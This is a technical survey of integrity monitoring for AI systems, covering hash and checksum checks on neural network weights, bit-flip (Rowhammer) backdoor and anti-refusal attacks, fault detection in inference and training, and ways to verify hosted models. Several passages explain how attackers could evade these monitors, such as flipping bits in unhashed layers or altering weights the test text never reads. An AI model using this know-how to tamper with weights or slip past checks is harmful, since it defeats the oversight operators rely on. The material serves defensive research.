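The Python interpreter is built to run any script, so a graph of its permitted paths allows harmful scripts as well as harmless ones. If an intruder replaces the robot's script, the interpreter's code will still match its hash, and every jump may be permitted. A file hash can catch the replacement if the baseline includes the script, but it cannot check instructions that arrive over a network and are never saved to a file.

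Code that a program generates while running poses a similar problem. Machine-learning software often generates instructions for the particular graphics processor it runs on, so the manufacturer may have no stored copy to compare them with. Joia Neto and colleagues' system intercepts requests to make new memory executable, scans the new code and removes instructions that could break the record's isolation. This protects the monitor but doesn't show that the generated code is what the robot's designers intended. If the software produces the same code each time, an operator could save the code from a trusted first run and use its hash to check later runs.

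Attacks that change only data can escape all of these checks. Abera and colleagues give the example of a program that reads data from one place in memory and sends it over a network. If an attacker changes the stored location to point to a secret key, the program sends out the key while following its usual path. Ammar and colleagues note that some attestation systems also record the program's input data, which can expose such changes, but the other computer still has to work out which values are wrong, a problem researchers have mostly neglected.

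The robot's neural network is almost entirely data in this sense. To choose a movement, the processor multiplies and adds the weights in much the same order whatever their values. A few selected bit flips in the weights could therefore ruin the robot's performance while the hash of its code and the record of its execution path looked normal.

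## How are a neural network's weights checked while it runs?

A hash or a manufacturer's signature on the weights file protects the robot's weights only until they are loaded into memory, where they may stay for weeks. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) describes an attack on image classifiers running on a chip whose main and graphics processors share one memory, as they do in many small robot computers. A second program on the machine used Rowhammer to flip selected bits after the classifier had loaded its weights but before it processed its first image, so a check at loading would have found nothing wrong. On average, the altered classifiers still labelled 86.3% of ordinary images correctly, but they gave the attacker's chosen label to 88.9% of images containing a trigger pattern. The result may not extend to robots, because Gao and colleagues had failed to add a trigger to a robot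 model by flipping bits.

A monitor can repeatedly hash the weights in memory, as a kernel check does with code, but this is slow because the weights take up seven gigabytes, far more than the code. The processor also reads all of them again to choose each movement. Wang and colleagues took 206 milliseconds to hash 24.3 MiB of weights (about 25 megabytes) with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. At that speed, hashing the robot's weights once would take almost a minute. Processors with built-in hashing instructions are faster, but a monitor that checks the weights before every movement needs a quicker method.

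### Hashing every weight

In *ModelShield* (2021), Guo, Liu and colleagues measured how much time it added to hash all of a network's weights each time the network produced an output. For three image classifiers running on a graphics card, SHA-256 added between 168% and 781% to the time per image. Two changes reduced the added time to between 0.1% and 1.8%.

The first change was to use xxHash, a much faster, non-cryptographic hash. The second was to divide each layer's data into chunks, hash all the chunks at the same time, and then hash the results together. A graphics card can do thousands of calculations at once, but a single hash has to process its data in order because each step uses the result of the one before. For a layer with n blocks of data, using √n chunks is fastest. A layer of 10,000 blocks then takes 99 steps to hash the chunks and 99 to combine the results, instead of 9,999.

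Guo and colleagues store the hashes in ordinary memory without a key, which would normally be a mistake. They argue that this is safe against Rowhammer because it can flip the bits in any one row of memory in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An attacker would almost always need flips in both directions to make a stored hash match altered weights. The argument is reasonable if the attacker has only Rowhammer, but not if an intruder has full control of the computer.

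### RADAR

An additive checksum is simpler than a hash. Engineers add up a group of numbers in advance, and a monitor later recomputes the sum to check for changes. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and 9, which sum to 14. Any single bit flip changes the sum. But if the bit worth 8 flips in both weights, 5 (0101) becomes 13 (1101), 9 (1001) becomes 1 (0001), and the sum is still 14. Two flips cancel whenever one adds what the other subtracts, so an attacker who knows which weights are summed together can choose flips that leave the sum unchanged.

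*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) made this harder in two ways. The first is masking, in which a secret key determines whether the monitor adds or subtracts each weight. If it adds the first weight and subtracts the second, the result is −4 before the attack and 12 after it. The same key would still miss two flips in the same direction, such as those that change weights of 5 and 1 to 13 and 9, because the result is 4 both times. Without the key, however, the attacker cannot tell which pairs of flips will cancel.

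The second is interleaving, which forms each group from weights that are far apart. In a layer of 128 weights, one group might contain weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. Damaging flips that are close together then mostly fall into different groups, where they can't cancel each other. The spacing can also be kept secret.

To save space, RADAR stores only two bits for each group. The monitor divides the group's sum by 128, drops the remainder and keeps the last two binary digits. RADAR divides by 128 because the top bit of an eight-bit weight is worth −128, and the attack studied in the paper mostly flips that bit. The top bit accounted for all 1,000 flips in one test network and 913 of 1,000 in another. A single flip of the top bit always changes the two computed digits. A flip of the bit worth 64 changes them only about half the time, and the chance halves again for each lower bit. If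 random corruption flips one bit in a group, RADAR should therefore detect it only about a quarter of the time, although most of the flips it misses barely change the weight.

Li and colleagues tested RADAR on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-18, with ten selected bit flips in each attack. RADAR detected more than 95% of the flips. One detected flip is enough to raise an alarm, so it would have missed far fewer than 5% of the attacks. In a simulated processor, RADAR with interleaving added 5.27% to ResNet-20's running time and 1.83% to ResNet-18's. A cyclic redundancy check, a common code for detecting accidental errors, added 27% and 9.7%.

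RADAR also crudely repairs a flagged group by setting all its weights to zero. This works well because most weights are already close to zero, while a flipped top bit makes a small weight very large. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing the flagged groups brought it back to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights and 66.3% with groups of 128, though the smaller groups need four times as much storage.

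An attacker who knows about RADAR could avoid flipping the top bits of the weights. On ResNet-20 this took about 30 flips instead of ten, and storing a third bit per group lets the monitor detect those flips too. Attacking the stored bits would be simpler. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepNcode* that one extra flip there would defeat the check. Li and colleagues assume this cannot happen because they keep the stored bits (5.6 kilobytes for ResNet-18) in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot flip them.

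Velčický and colleagues make attacks harder by storing each weight in a longer code. In their example, changing a weight from 5 to −3 takes seven bit flips instead of one. The number of flips needed for a successful attack rose by up to 12.4 times for eight-bit networks, but the weights took up at least 50% more memory. For the warehouse robot, that would be another 3.5 gigabytes or more.

### HASHTAG

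A monitor can also save time by checking only some of the layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, choose the ones that an attacker is most likely to target. For each weight, they estimate how much the network's error would change if the weight's sign flipped:

sensitivity = (weight × rate at which the error changes with that weight)²

They average the five highest scores in each layer and hash the layers with the highest averages.

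The monitor computes a one-byte hash for each layer. It starts with a list of the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. At each weight, it combines the previous result with the weight bit by bit, then looks up the answer in the list to get the next result. The final result is the layer's hash. Different inputs to the list always give different outputs, so altering one weight always changes the hash. If an attacker alters two or more weights, there is a one in 256 chance that a later alteration undoes the effect of an earlier one. The monitor reads the weights in a secret order to keep the attacker from working out the hash.

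Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers 50 times each. Hashing one to five layers of each network was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. This took two of 21 layers in ResNet-18 and five of 53 in MobileNetV2. On a small computer of the kind used in robots, hashing took less than 1% of the time the graphics processor took to run the network. With only 50 attacks per network, the true miss rate for any one network could still be as high as about 6%.

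The more serious doubt is whether an attacker could do damage while avoiding the layers that HASHTAG hashes. The threat model allows the attacker to know which layers these are, but the attacks in the tests did not try to avoid them. Such an attacker might still find damaging bit flips in other layers, as Gao and colleagues did with one stage of a robot model out of reach. HASHTAG's threat model also excludes random flips, and a monitor that hashes two layers cannot detect them in the other 19.

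### SILK

Some computers encrypt the weights in memory, but encryption alone does not detect changes. *Tessera* (2026), which describes a design for encrypting weights on small devices, acknowledges that an attacker who can write to memory could flip encrypted bits and corrupt the decrypted weights without raising an alarm. Keyed checks would detect this, but millions of them would not fit on the chip, and if they are kept in ordinary memory, the chip has to fetch them along with the weights. Using fewer checks that each cover more data reduces the fetching, but the chip then has to wait for more data before it can verify any of it.

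In *SILK*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hide most of the check data in the weights themselves. Their design is for a chip that runs language models with low-precision weights, often only four bits each. They assume that nothing outside the chip can be trusted, and that an attacker can alter data in memory, rearrange it or replace it with an older version.

Before the model is installed, a program divides its weights into units of 512 and hides a 36-bit check in the lowest bits of each unit. Flipping the lowest bit of a four-bit weight changes the weight by only one step, so the program can flip some of these bits with little harm. A secret key defines 36 overlapping subsets of the unit's 512 lowest bits, and each bit of the check determines whether one subset must contain an odd or even number of ones. Many combinations of flips satisfy all 36 conditions. The program looks for one that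 does little damage and compensates by adjusting weights it has not yet rounded.

Hiding the checks at fixed positions in TinyLlama, a small language model, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 29.5%. SILK's method, which includes this compensation, raised it by 0.07%.

The 36-bit checks come from a keyed chain, a calculation that runs through the units in order so that each result depends on everything before it. Hiding a check in a unit's lowest bits changes the data being checked, so SILK leaves those bits out of the unit's own check and includes them in the next one. The check for unit 5 therefore depends on the upper bits of unit 5 and on all of units 1 to 4. A separate 128-bit keyed check follows each segment of 32 units and covers the whole segment, including the last unit's lowest bits.

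When the model runs, the chip repeats the chain calculation as the weights arrive. Each unit that passes its check waits in a buffer, and the chip can compute with it only after the next unit has also passed. The results stay on the chip until the 128-bit check has passed too. If any check fails, the chip discards the results, so a robot's motors would never receive a command based on weights that failed a check.

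The chip locks the key after 64 failures, which stops an attacker from guessing repeatedly. An attacker who could keep flipping bits might trigger this lock to disable the robot, but SILK's threat model excludes such attacks.

SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, at four bytes per clock cycle. A design with one keyed check for every 256-byte block and another for every 32 blocks added 1.95%. Much of this gap depends on the block size, because the same design added 1.19% with 512-byte blocks.

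These figures come from simulations of a custom circuit, so SILK can't be installed on an existing graphics card. The checking hardware takes up 25% as much space as the small accelerator in the test. The reading speed was also low, at four bytes per cycle. That is 2.4 gigabytes a second at the clock speed used for the area and power estimates, 600 million cycles a second, and the warehouse robot would need about three seconds to read its weights once. Reading four times as fast raised the overhead to 1.07%, assuming a faster checking circuit that the team had not yet shown to be feasible.

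### SANAI

After an alarm, the robot would normally have to stop and load clean weights. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) try to restore the original values on the spot with an error-correcting code. It works like the code in error-correcting memory but can repair many more errors. They first flip random bits in one layer at a time to see which layers matter most, then protect only the top bits of each weight in those layers. The version for language models groups the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all.

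Each group has 88 check bits, which is more bits than the data they protect. SANAI hides them in the low bits of the less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. A secret key determines which values hold them. The space in these layers runs out when about 48% of the weights are protected.

The code restores a group exactly if no more than 12 of its bits, including check bits, are wrong. If 12% of the 48 data bits are wrong and the check bits are intact, a group has about six errors on average, well within the limit. With this code, ResNet-18 kept 93.1% accuracy on small images when 12% of bits were wrong, compared with 95.1% without errors. An unprotected copy did no better than guessing when 8% of bits were wrong.

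The 12% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the errors fell only in the protected layers, which held about a fifth of ResNet-18's weights, and not in the layers that held the check data. When errors fell in those layers too, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 10.8% for the unprotected network. Language models lost more accuracy when some of the check data had to be stored in the layers exposed to errors. With 6% of bits wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 77.9% to 51.9%.

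Rahaman and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attack could realistically leave the check data intact, because Rowhammer affects particular regions of memory. That is plausible for attackers who target the most sensitive weights, but an attacker who knew about SANAI could target the check data too.

How well the code repairs selected flips depends heavily on which weights share a group. One test used 500 selected flips in ResNet-18 and a lighter version of the code that repairs up to four errors per group. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups had more errors than the code could repair, with up to 14 in a single group, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When a secret key scattered the weights among groups, the same flips put at most three errors in any group, and accuracy returned to 94.9%. Accuracy can stay low even when the code repairs every group. In a version of ResNet-18 trained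 on a larger set of photographs, it was still 1.5% after the repairs because the attack had also damaged the 90% of weights that the code did not protect.

The repair takes place in software. The team also designed a small circuit that checks weights as the processor reads them, but it only raises an alarm. When a block had too many errors, a version that made repairs itself changed the wrong bits without warning in 44% to 47% of cases.

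### Cached attention data

A neural network also produces temporary numbers as it runs. Most last only until the next layer has used them, but language models keep some for much longer. For each token (a word or part of a word) it reads, a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values. It uses them in attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token matters to the next one. Programs that run language models cache the keys and values to avoid recomputing them.

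An AI agent that reads a company's email and pays its invoices may begin every request with the same instructions. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, keeps one copy of the cached data for this shared text and reuses it for every request. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in this copy. Each number had 16 bits, and for 13 of those positions, most flips changed at least one answer but fewer than 1% produced obvious nonsense. In one description of a poster, "Helium" became "Oxygen". The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests, because every request read the same damaged copy.

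A manufacturer cannot supply a reference for the cache, because the model computes it while running. But vLLM stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and does not alter a block once it is full, so Yamamoto and Matsuura added a step that hashes each block when it fills and again whenever a request reuses it. If the hashes differ, the program discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. A match shows only that the block has not changed since it was stored. If the weights were already corrupt, the block would hold wrong values from the start and the hashes would still match.

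The method detected all 120 flips in the test, with no false alarms. The model produced 13.80 tokens a second with the check and 13.69 without it, so any slowdown was too small to measure. However, the test conditions were favourable. The computer handled one request at a time, and its main and graphics processors shared one memory, whereas a separate graphics card would have to send each block to the main processor for hashing. The shared text was also only about 100 tokens long. Each block takes up 2.25 MiB, so instructions of 10,000 tokens would require hashing about 1.4 GiB for every request.

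A bit flip that happens after the check but before the model reads the block goes undetected until the next request. vLLM's maintainers declined the change because they did not consider the attack plausible in current use. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can use Rowhammer to flip bits in a chosen shared block, but the check would also detect accidental flips.

Software bugs can also make the program read an intact block that belongs to another request, or one that it has not finished writing. Hashes don't address these bugs. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a tool that records which request may read each block and which parts of the block contain valid data. The tool covered all 29 such bugs from the history of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and found eight new violations. It added 3.0% to the time per token on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. It is intended for testing and for investigating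 failures.

SILK also protects cached data and the short-lived values between layers. These values change too often to search slowly for harmless bits, so SILK uses spare codes. For example, many eight-bit formats never use −128. SILK lets that code also stand for zero, so the chip can write a zero in two ways, and its choice stores one check bit. When there are too few zeros, SILK overwrites some of the lowest bits. In simulated attention calculations, this added at most 0.15% to the running time at four bytes per cycle.

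### Comparing the methods

The overheads in the table come from different networks and hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | What it covers | Attacker assumed | Detection or repair | Overhead | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield, Guo and colleagues | All weights | Has only Rowhammer | Detects, then reloads the weights | 0.1% to 1.8% of running time | Ordinary graphics card |
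| RADAR, Li and colleagues | All weights, mainly their top bits | Uses Rowhammer without knowing the key or spacing | Detects, then sets damaged groups to zero | 1.8% to 5.3% of running time | A few kilobytes of protected memory |
| HASHTAG, Javaheripi and Koushanfar | One to five layers | Selects flips without knowing the reading order | Detects | Under 1% of running time | Ordinary small computer, preferably with protected memory |
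| SILK, Qi and colleagues | Weights and temporary values | Controls everything outside the chip | Detects, then discards results | 0.41% of weight-reading time | Custom chip |
| SANAI, Rahaman and colleagues | Top bits in up to about 48% of weights | Does not know the key and spares the check data | Repairs | No extra memory | None for repair; optional custom circuit for detection |
| Cache hashing, Yamamoto and Matsuura | Shared cached attention data | Flips single bits in the cache | Detects, then recomputes | Too small to measure in one test | Ordinary graphics hardware |

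ModelShield covers every weight and needs no special hardware, so it looks like the easiest choice for the warehouse robot, but its overhead may not stay low with a language model. An image classifier typically uses each weight many times per image, so reading the weights once more adds little time. A language model that produces one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights, so a monitor that reads them all again could nearly double the time per token. RADAR and SILK avoid the second reading by checking weights as they arrive from memory.

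Other methods don't read the weights. *BARE-AI* (2026) reports using performance monitors built into the chip to detect up to 98% of attacks on image models. *LM-Fix* (2025) compares values from a test run with stored ones, an approach covered in the next section.

Weight checks can also miss tampering if the manufacturer compiles the network into a stand-alone program, which some do to make it run faster. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that defences designed for models in frameworks such as PyTorch do not adequately protect these compiled versions. An attacker can flip bits in the program's instructions without changing any weights, so the monitor also has to check the code in memory.

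## How can a computation be checked against a second run or a known answer?

A defective circuit can multiply two correct weights and get the wrong answer. Hashing the weights won't reveal this, because nothing in memory has changed. Engineers have to check the calculation instead. They can run it again and compare the results, use arithmetic to predict what the results should add up to, or run the system on an input whose correct output they recorded earlier.

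### Two copies and three copies

Suppose the warehouse robot has two computers that process the same camera image. One calculates a wheel speed of 0.8 metres a second and the other calculates 3.1. At least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which, so the robot has to stop or repeat the calculation. If a third computer also calculates 0.8, the robot can use the majority result and keep working.

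A vote among three copies tolerates one fault. If two computers make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one, and a fault in the component that counts the votes can make the whole scheme fail. The extra copies also use chip area and power, and *LM-Fix* calls both duplication and triplication impractical for large deployments.

Running the calculation twice on one computer is cheaper. This catches a temporary fault that disappears before the second run, such as a particle changing a value in a register. A circuit with a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times, and two runs that read the same corrupted weights will also agree.

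Identical copies share their design errors too. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the rocket had two units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one running as a spare, with identical hardware and software. Both tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the number was too large. It depended on horizontal speed, and the software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly than Ariane 5.

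The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. The spare unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. It read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had designed the units to shut down after any such error. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures, because the spare then probably still works. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced, among other corrections, that the unit should no longer shut down its processor when it detects a fault.

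Ariane 5 had a backup unit instead of a majority vote among three, but a third identical unit would have failed too. Three copies of one neural network can also fail together. For example, all three may act on a false instruction taped to a shelf. Three networks trained differently would be less likely to share a mistake, but they would also choose slightly different movements when nothing was wrong, so someone would have to decide how much disagreement to allow.

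### Predicting the sum of the outputs

Much of a neural network's work is multiplying its inputs by matrices, which are grids of weights. These multiplications take between 43% and 97% of language models' running time, according to figures that Altenbernd and colleagues cite. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham described in 1984, checks them with a few extra sums instead of a full second run.

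Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input (5, 6). The two outputs are:

(1 × 5) + (2 × 6) = 17

(3 × 5) + (4 × 6) = 39

They add up to 56. Engineers can predict this total by adding up the columns of the matrix in advance, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying these sums by the same input:

(4 × 5) + (6 × 6) = 56

Suppose the bit worth 8 flips in the weight 4, changing it to 12. The second output rises to 87 and the total to 104, but the total calculated from the stored column sums is still 56, so the check fails. It would also fail if the weights were correct but a circuit multiplied them wrongly.

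A second set of sums can locate the error. If engineers count the second row twice, the column sums become (7, 10) and the expected total is 95. The actual outputs give 17 + (2 × 87) = 191, which is 96 too high. The ordinary total was 48 too high. Since 96 is twice 48, the error is in the second row, and subtracting 48 from 87 restores the correct output of 39. This works only if a single output is wrong.

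For a matrix with 4,000 rows, using one set of column sums adds one row's worth of multiplications, an increase of 0.025%. The processor also has to add up the outputs, so the total overhead is higher.

Changes to weights in the same column can cancel out, as with the additive checksums in the previous section. A more serious limit is that the method works only for linear calculations, where the total of the outputs can be worked out from the stored sums. Between multiplications, many networks replace negative numbers with zero or apply some other non-linear step. For example, outputs of 17 and −39 add up to −22, but replacing the −39 with zero changes the total to 17, which can't be worked out from the stored sums.

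Altenbernd and colleagues conclude that the method usually protects only a limited part of a language model's training. They also cite Ma and others, who tried it on faulty machines from a real data centre. It mostly failed, which suggests that the faults lay outside the multiplication circuits. Tests with simulated faults may therefore overstate how well a method works, because researchers often place the faults in the part of the computation that the method checks.

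### A test input with a known answer

LM-Fix checks all the steps together by running the whole model on a fixed test text. Before the model goes into use, engineers feed it the text and store numbers that its last layer produces just before the model picks the next token. The monitor later runs the same text, compares the results with the stored numbers, and raises an alarm if there is any difference. The stored numbers take up less than a kilobyte.

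The length of the text matters a lot. The researchers flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten language models, and the table gives the range across them. The overhead is for a test after every response of up to 200 tokens.

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
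| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

LM-Fix recommends 200 tokens and reports detecting over 94% of single-bit flips. The average across the ten models was 94.7%, but five of them fell below 94%. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of the weights and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text.

Unlike a hash of the weights, the test can reveal a fault in the processor's cache or arithmetic circuits, if the fault is still present when the test runs. LM-Fix runs the test after the model has written a response but before the user receives it. A brief fault could still corrupt the response and disappear before the test, so the response is not quite guaranteed to come from an uncorrupted model, although the paper says it is.

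After an alarm, the monitor compares each layer's output with a stored output to find the damaged layer. It then works out which rows and columns of the layer's weights have changed and solves equations for the original values. The method can restore up to 50 weights per layer. It uses 1.9% to 5% more memory and is over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

The evidence on attackers is more limited. LM-Fix detected two published attacks in every trial. These attacks flip between 5 and 25 bits so that a model stops refusing to produce harmful content. All the trials used one model, and neither attack was designed to avoid detection. LM-Fix assumes that an attacker knows the model's design and weights, but it reports no trial in which the attacker also knows the test text.

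Such an attacker would look for changes that the test would not detect. Many language models have a table that turns each token into numbers, and they read only the rows for tokens in their input. A test text of 200 tokens leaves most of that table unread, so an attacker might alter the row for one rare word without changing the result. Engineers could make this harder by keeping several texts secret and choosing among them at random, though an intruder who can read the monitor's memory would find them.

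LM-Fix's argument for testing only every few minutes no longer holds, at least on graphics cards without error correction. It argues that such tests would be enough because Rowhammer is slow, and cites GPUHammer for a figure of about 30 hours per memory bank to cause a useful flip. But in GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues spent those 30 hours searching each bank for weak cells, and they hammered each pattern for only 128 milliseconds. An attacker who already knows where a weak cell is may need far less time. GPUThor later produced thousands of times as many flips as GPUHammer on the same model of card.

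### Why two correct runs can differ

LM-Fix raises an alarm if its numbers differ at all. That works only if a healthy system produces exactly the same numbers every time, and neural networks often do not. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result.

In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so the format cannot represent 257. If a processor adds 1 to 256, it rounds the result back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two ones first and then adds their sum to 256, it gets 258. Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such differences smaller but does not remove them.

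A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small calculations, and the order in which it combines them can vary, which can slightly change the result. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list other causes of variation, including different graphics cards, software versions and ways of dividing a model among several cards. These small differences can grow as they pass through the network. An operator who records a reference on one robot may therefore get false alarms on another with a newer chip, or on the same robot after a software update.

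The operator can make the calculation repeatable by fixing the hardware, software and order of the steps, or can accept differences up to a set tolerance. A tolerance also lets small alterations through. Suppose the column-sum check above accepts any total within 1 of the prediction. Changing the weight 4 to 4.1 raises the total by 0.6, so the check passes. An attacker who knows the tolerance can keep the effect of each change within it, while a random flip in a high bit will usually exceed it by a wide margin.

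### Detecting faults during training

Silent corruption during training can end up in the finished weights. A hash recorded afterwards would be computed from the damaged weights and could not reveal the fault, so the fault needs to be caught during training.

Repeating all the training calculations would take a lot of computation, so *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats only those whose faults are hardest to see. Xia, Xu and colleagues injected faults into different parts of small language models and found that most of the faults caused a sudden jump in the values passing through the network. Faults in the queries and keys that attention compares barely showed at first but did the most lasting damage. TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.

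For the rest of the forward pass (the part of each training step where the model processes text), the system measures how much selected layers enlarge the values passing through them. Six graphics processors share the work and use the same weights, so one whose measurement differs sharply from the others probably has a fault. After an alarm, the system repeats the training step before changing any weights.

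In 1,628 training steps without faults, TrainSDC raised one false alarm. It detected 71% of the faults injected into the forward pass of Llama 3.2 1B and 63% of those in Qwen3-0.6B. It detected larger faults much more often. The rates were 86% and 78% when a fault corrupted 100,000 values, but 43% and 41% when it corrupted ten. TrainSDC caught every fault in the queries and keys themselves. The overhead was 1.65% for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

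A lower alarm threshold would have caught more faults on only one of the two models. In a separate test of the comparison between processors, the lowest threshold caught all 48 small faults in Llama but also raised false alarms on 33 of 200 clean steps. Raising the threshold by 50% cut the false alarms to three and the detected faults to 17. On Qwen, the system caught seven of 48 small faults at every threshold, so the lowest one only added false alarms. Xia and colleagues chose a threshold that produced no false alarms in either test.

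Many faults went undetected, but training still ended close to where it would have without any faults, partly because a third measure limits damage without detecting faults. Training computes gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight. Most gradients are tiny numbers with many zeros in their exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros to a one makes the number much larger. TrainSDC therefore multiplies everything by 32,768 before computing the gradients and divides by the same number afterwards. In between, more of the exponent bits are ones, and flipping a one makes the number smaller, which does much less harm.

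All the faults in this test were temporary, and the researchers switched them off while repeating a flagged step. A permanently defective circuit could corrupt both computations of the queries and keys in the same way.

Altenbernd and colleagues use a simpler detector. It tracks how much the weights change at each training step and repeats the step if that amount jumps. At the chosen setting, it raised no false alarms in fault-free training runs, and repeating the flagged steps kept the finished models as good as those trained without faults. They measured an overhead of about 1%. Xia and colleagues measured 11% to 12% for their own version of the detector and found that it helped much less against faults that corrupted only ten values. Their comparison deserves some caution because they designed a rival method, but the large gap in overhead suggests that the overhead depends heavily on how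 engineers build the detector.

### Models that someone else runs

The company whose agent pays invoices may rent its language model from a cloud provider, in which case it cannot hash the weights on the provider's computers. The provider might switch to a cheaper model, store the weights less precisely or add hidden instructions, and an intruder could make the same changes without the provider noticing.

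With TOPLOC, the provider supplies a record of the calculation along with the text. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least, and stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Just as two points determine a straight line, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The provider therefore doesn't have to store the position of each value, which reduces the record to 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

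The checker runs the same model on the finished text and compares its values with the record. This is faster than generating the text because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. The record passes if at most 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent and the remaining digits are close enough.

Ong and colleagues based that limit on measurements. When both sides used the same model, at most 28 exponents differed, even with different graphics cards and software. When the provider used another model, at least 125 differed. A hidden instruction to praise tacos in every response changed at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but slight retraining or a small change to the instructions would be harder to detect. A provider can also cheat by writing the text with a small model and then running the promised model over it once to produce a valid record.

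The checker can examine a sample of responses instead of all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model using text generated on untrusted computers. The project used TOPLOC to check the text up to 100 times faster than it was generated, with the option of checking only a random sample. If a provider cheats on 50 batches and the checker examines a random 5% of all batches, the chance of catching at least one bad batch is about 92%.

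TOPLOC requires the checker to have the weights and a graphics card that can run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for the graphics card. The provider first sends a commitment, a short value that ties it to the internal numbers from every layer. The checker then picks some of those numbers and asks for proof that they match the commitment. It also recomputes them from the weights and checks that the results agree within a tolerance. For a response that took Llama 2 about ten seconds, this added 0.97% to the provider's time, and checking took 12 milliseconds.

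Baser and colleagues report that their method detected 96.0% of attacks, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. They designed some attacks to leave the last layer's values nearly unchanged, and TOPLOC is worst at detecting these, so the gap is weak evidence about how the methods compare on ordinary faults. Their method misses changes within the tolerance and changes in layers that the checker does not pick. If the checker always picks the most influential layers, a provider who knows this can alter the others freely, though only 4% of attacks then escaped detection and changed the output. When the checker picked layers at random, that figure rose to 11%, although fewer attacks escaped detection overall.

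The method also depends on a trusted setup, in which someone has to generate secret numbers and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A cryptographic proof of every step would cover every layer, but producing one for Llama 2 takes more than 13 minutes.

Some tests need no cooperation from the provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one in which the checker sends a prompt once to the hosted model and many times to its own copy of the model, then scores all the answers and ranks the hosted one among them. If the two models are identical and the copy gives 99 answers, the hosted answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If the hosted answers cluster at one end of the ranking over many prompts, the models probably differ. The prompts should look ordinary, because a dishonest provider could recognise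 test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A customer who has no copy of a hosted model can compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some providers return with each token. The probabilities can reveal a small change even when the text stays the same, and a test takes 28 tokens of input and 20 of output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the customer sees only the answers.

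| Method | What the checker must hold | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues | The weights and a graphics card that can run them | A 258-byte record for every 32 tokens |
| TensorCommitments, Baser and colleagues | The weights and the public numbers from the setup | A commitment, and proofs on request |
| Rank-based test | A working copy of the model | Answers only |
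| Log probability tracking | Earlier probabilities from the same service | Token probabilities |
| Token-efficient change detection | Earlier answers from the same service | Answers only |

Comparing a service with its own past cannot show whether it started with the promised model or why the model changed. The log probability study checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were widespread. It had no independent record of the providers' changes, so it could not confirm individual alarms. If providers often change their models without notice, most alarms will come from routine updates, so a customer looking for tampering will need the provider to announce each new version.

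## How does a monitor learn what a program or AI agent normally does?

A company that rents its language model cannot hash the weights, but it can record everything its agent does. If the agent has always looked up the order before paying an invoice, and then pays one without doing so, someone should investigate. A behavioural profile expresses such expectations in a form a computer can check. The monitor doesn't need the correct output for each input, so the method also suits systems that rarely repeat their behaviour exactly.

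### Short sequences of system calls

A program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. An intruder who takes over a program usually needs system calls to harm the rest of the computer. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, therefore profiled programs only by the order of their system calls, ignoring details such as the timing of the calls and the names of the files.

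Suppose the warehouse robot has a small program that opens a log file, reads it, sends the contents to the office and closes the file. When it does this twice, it makes eight calls:

open, read, send, close, open, read, send, close

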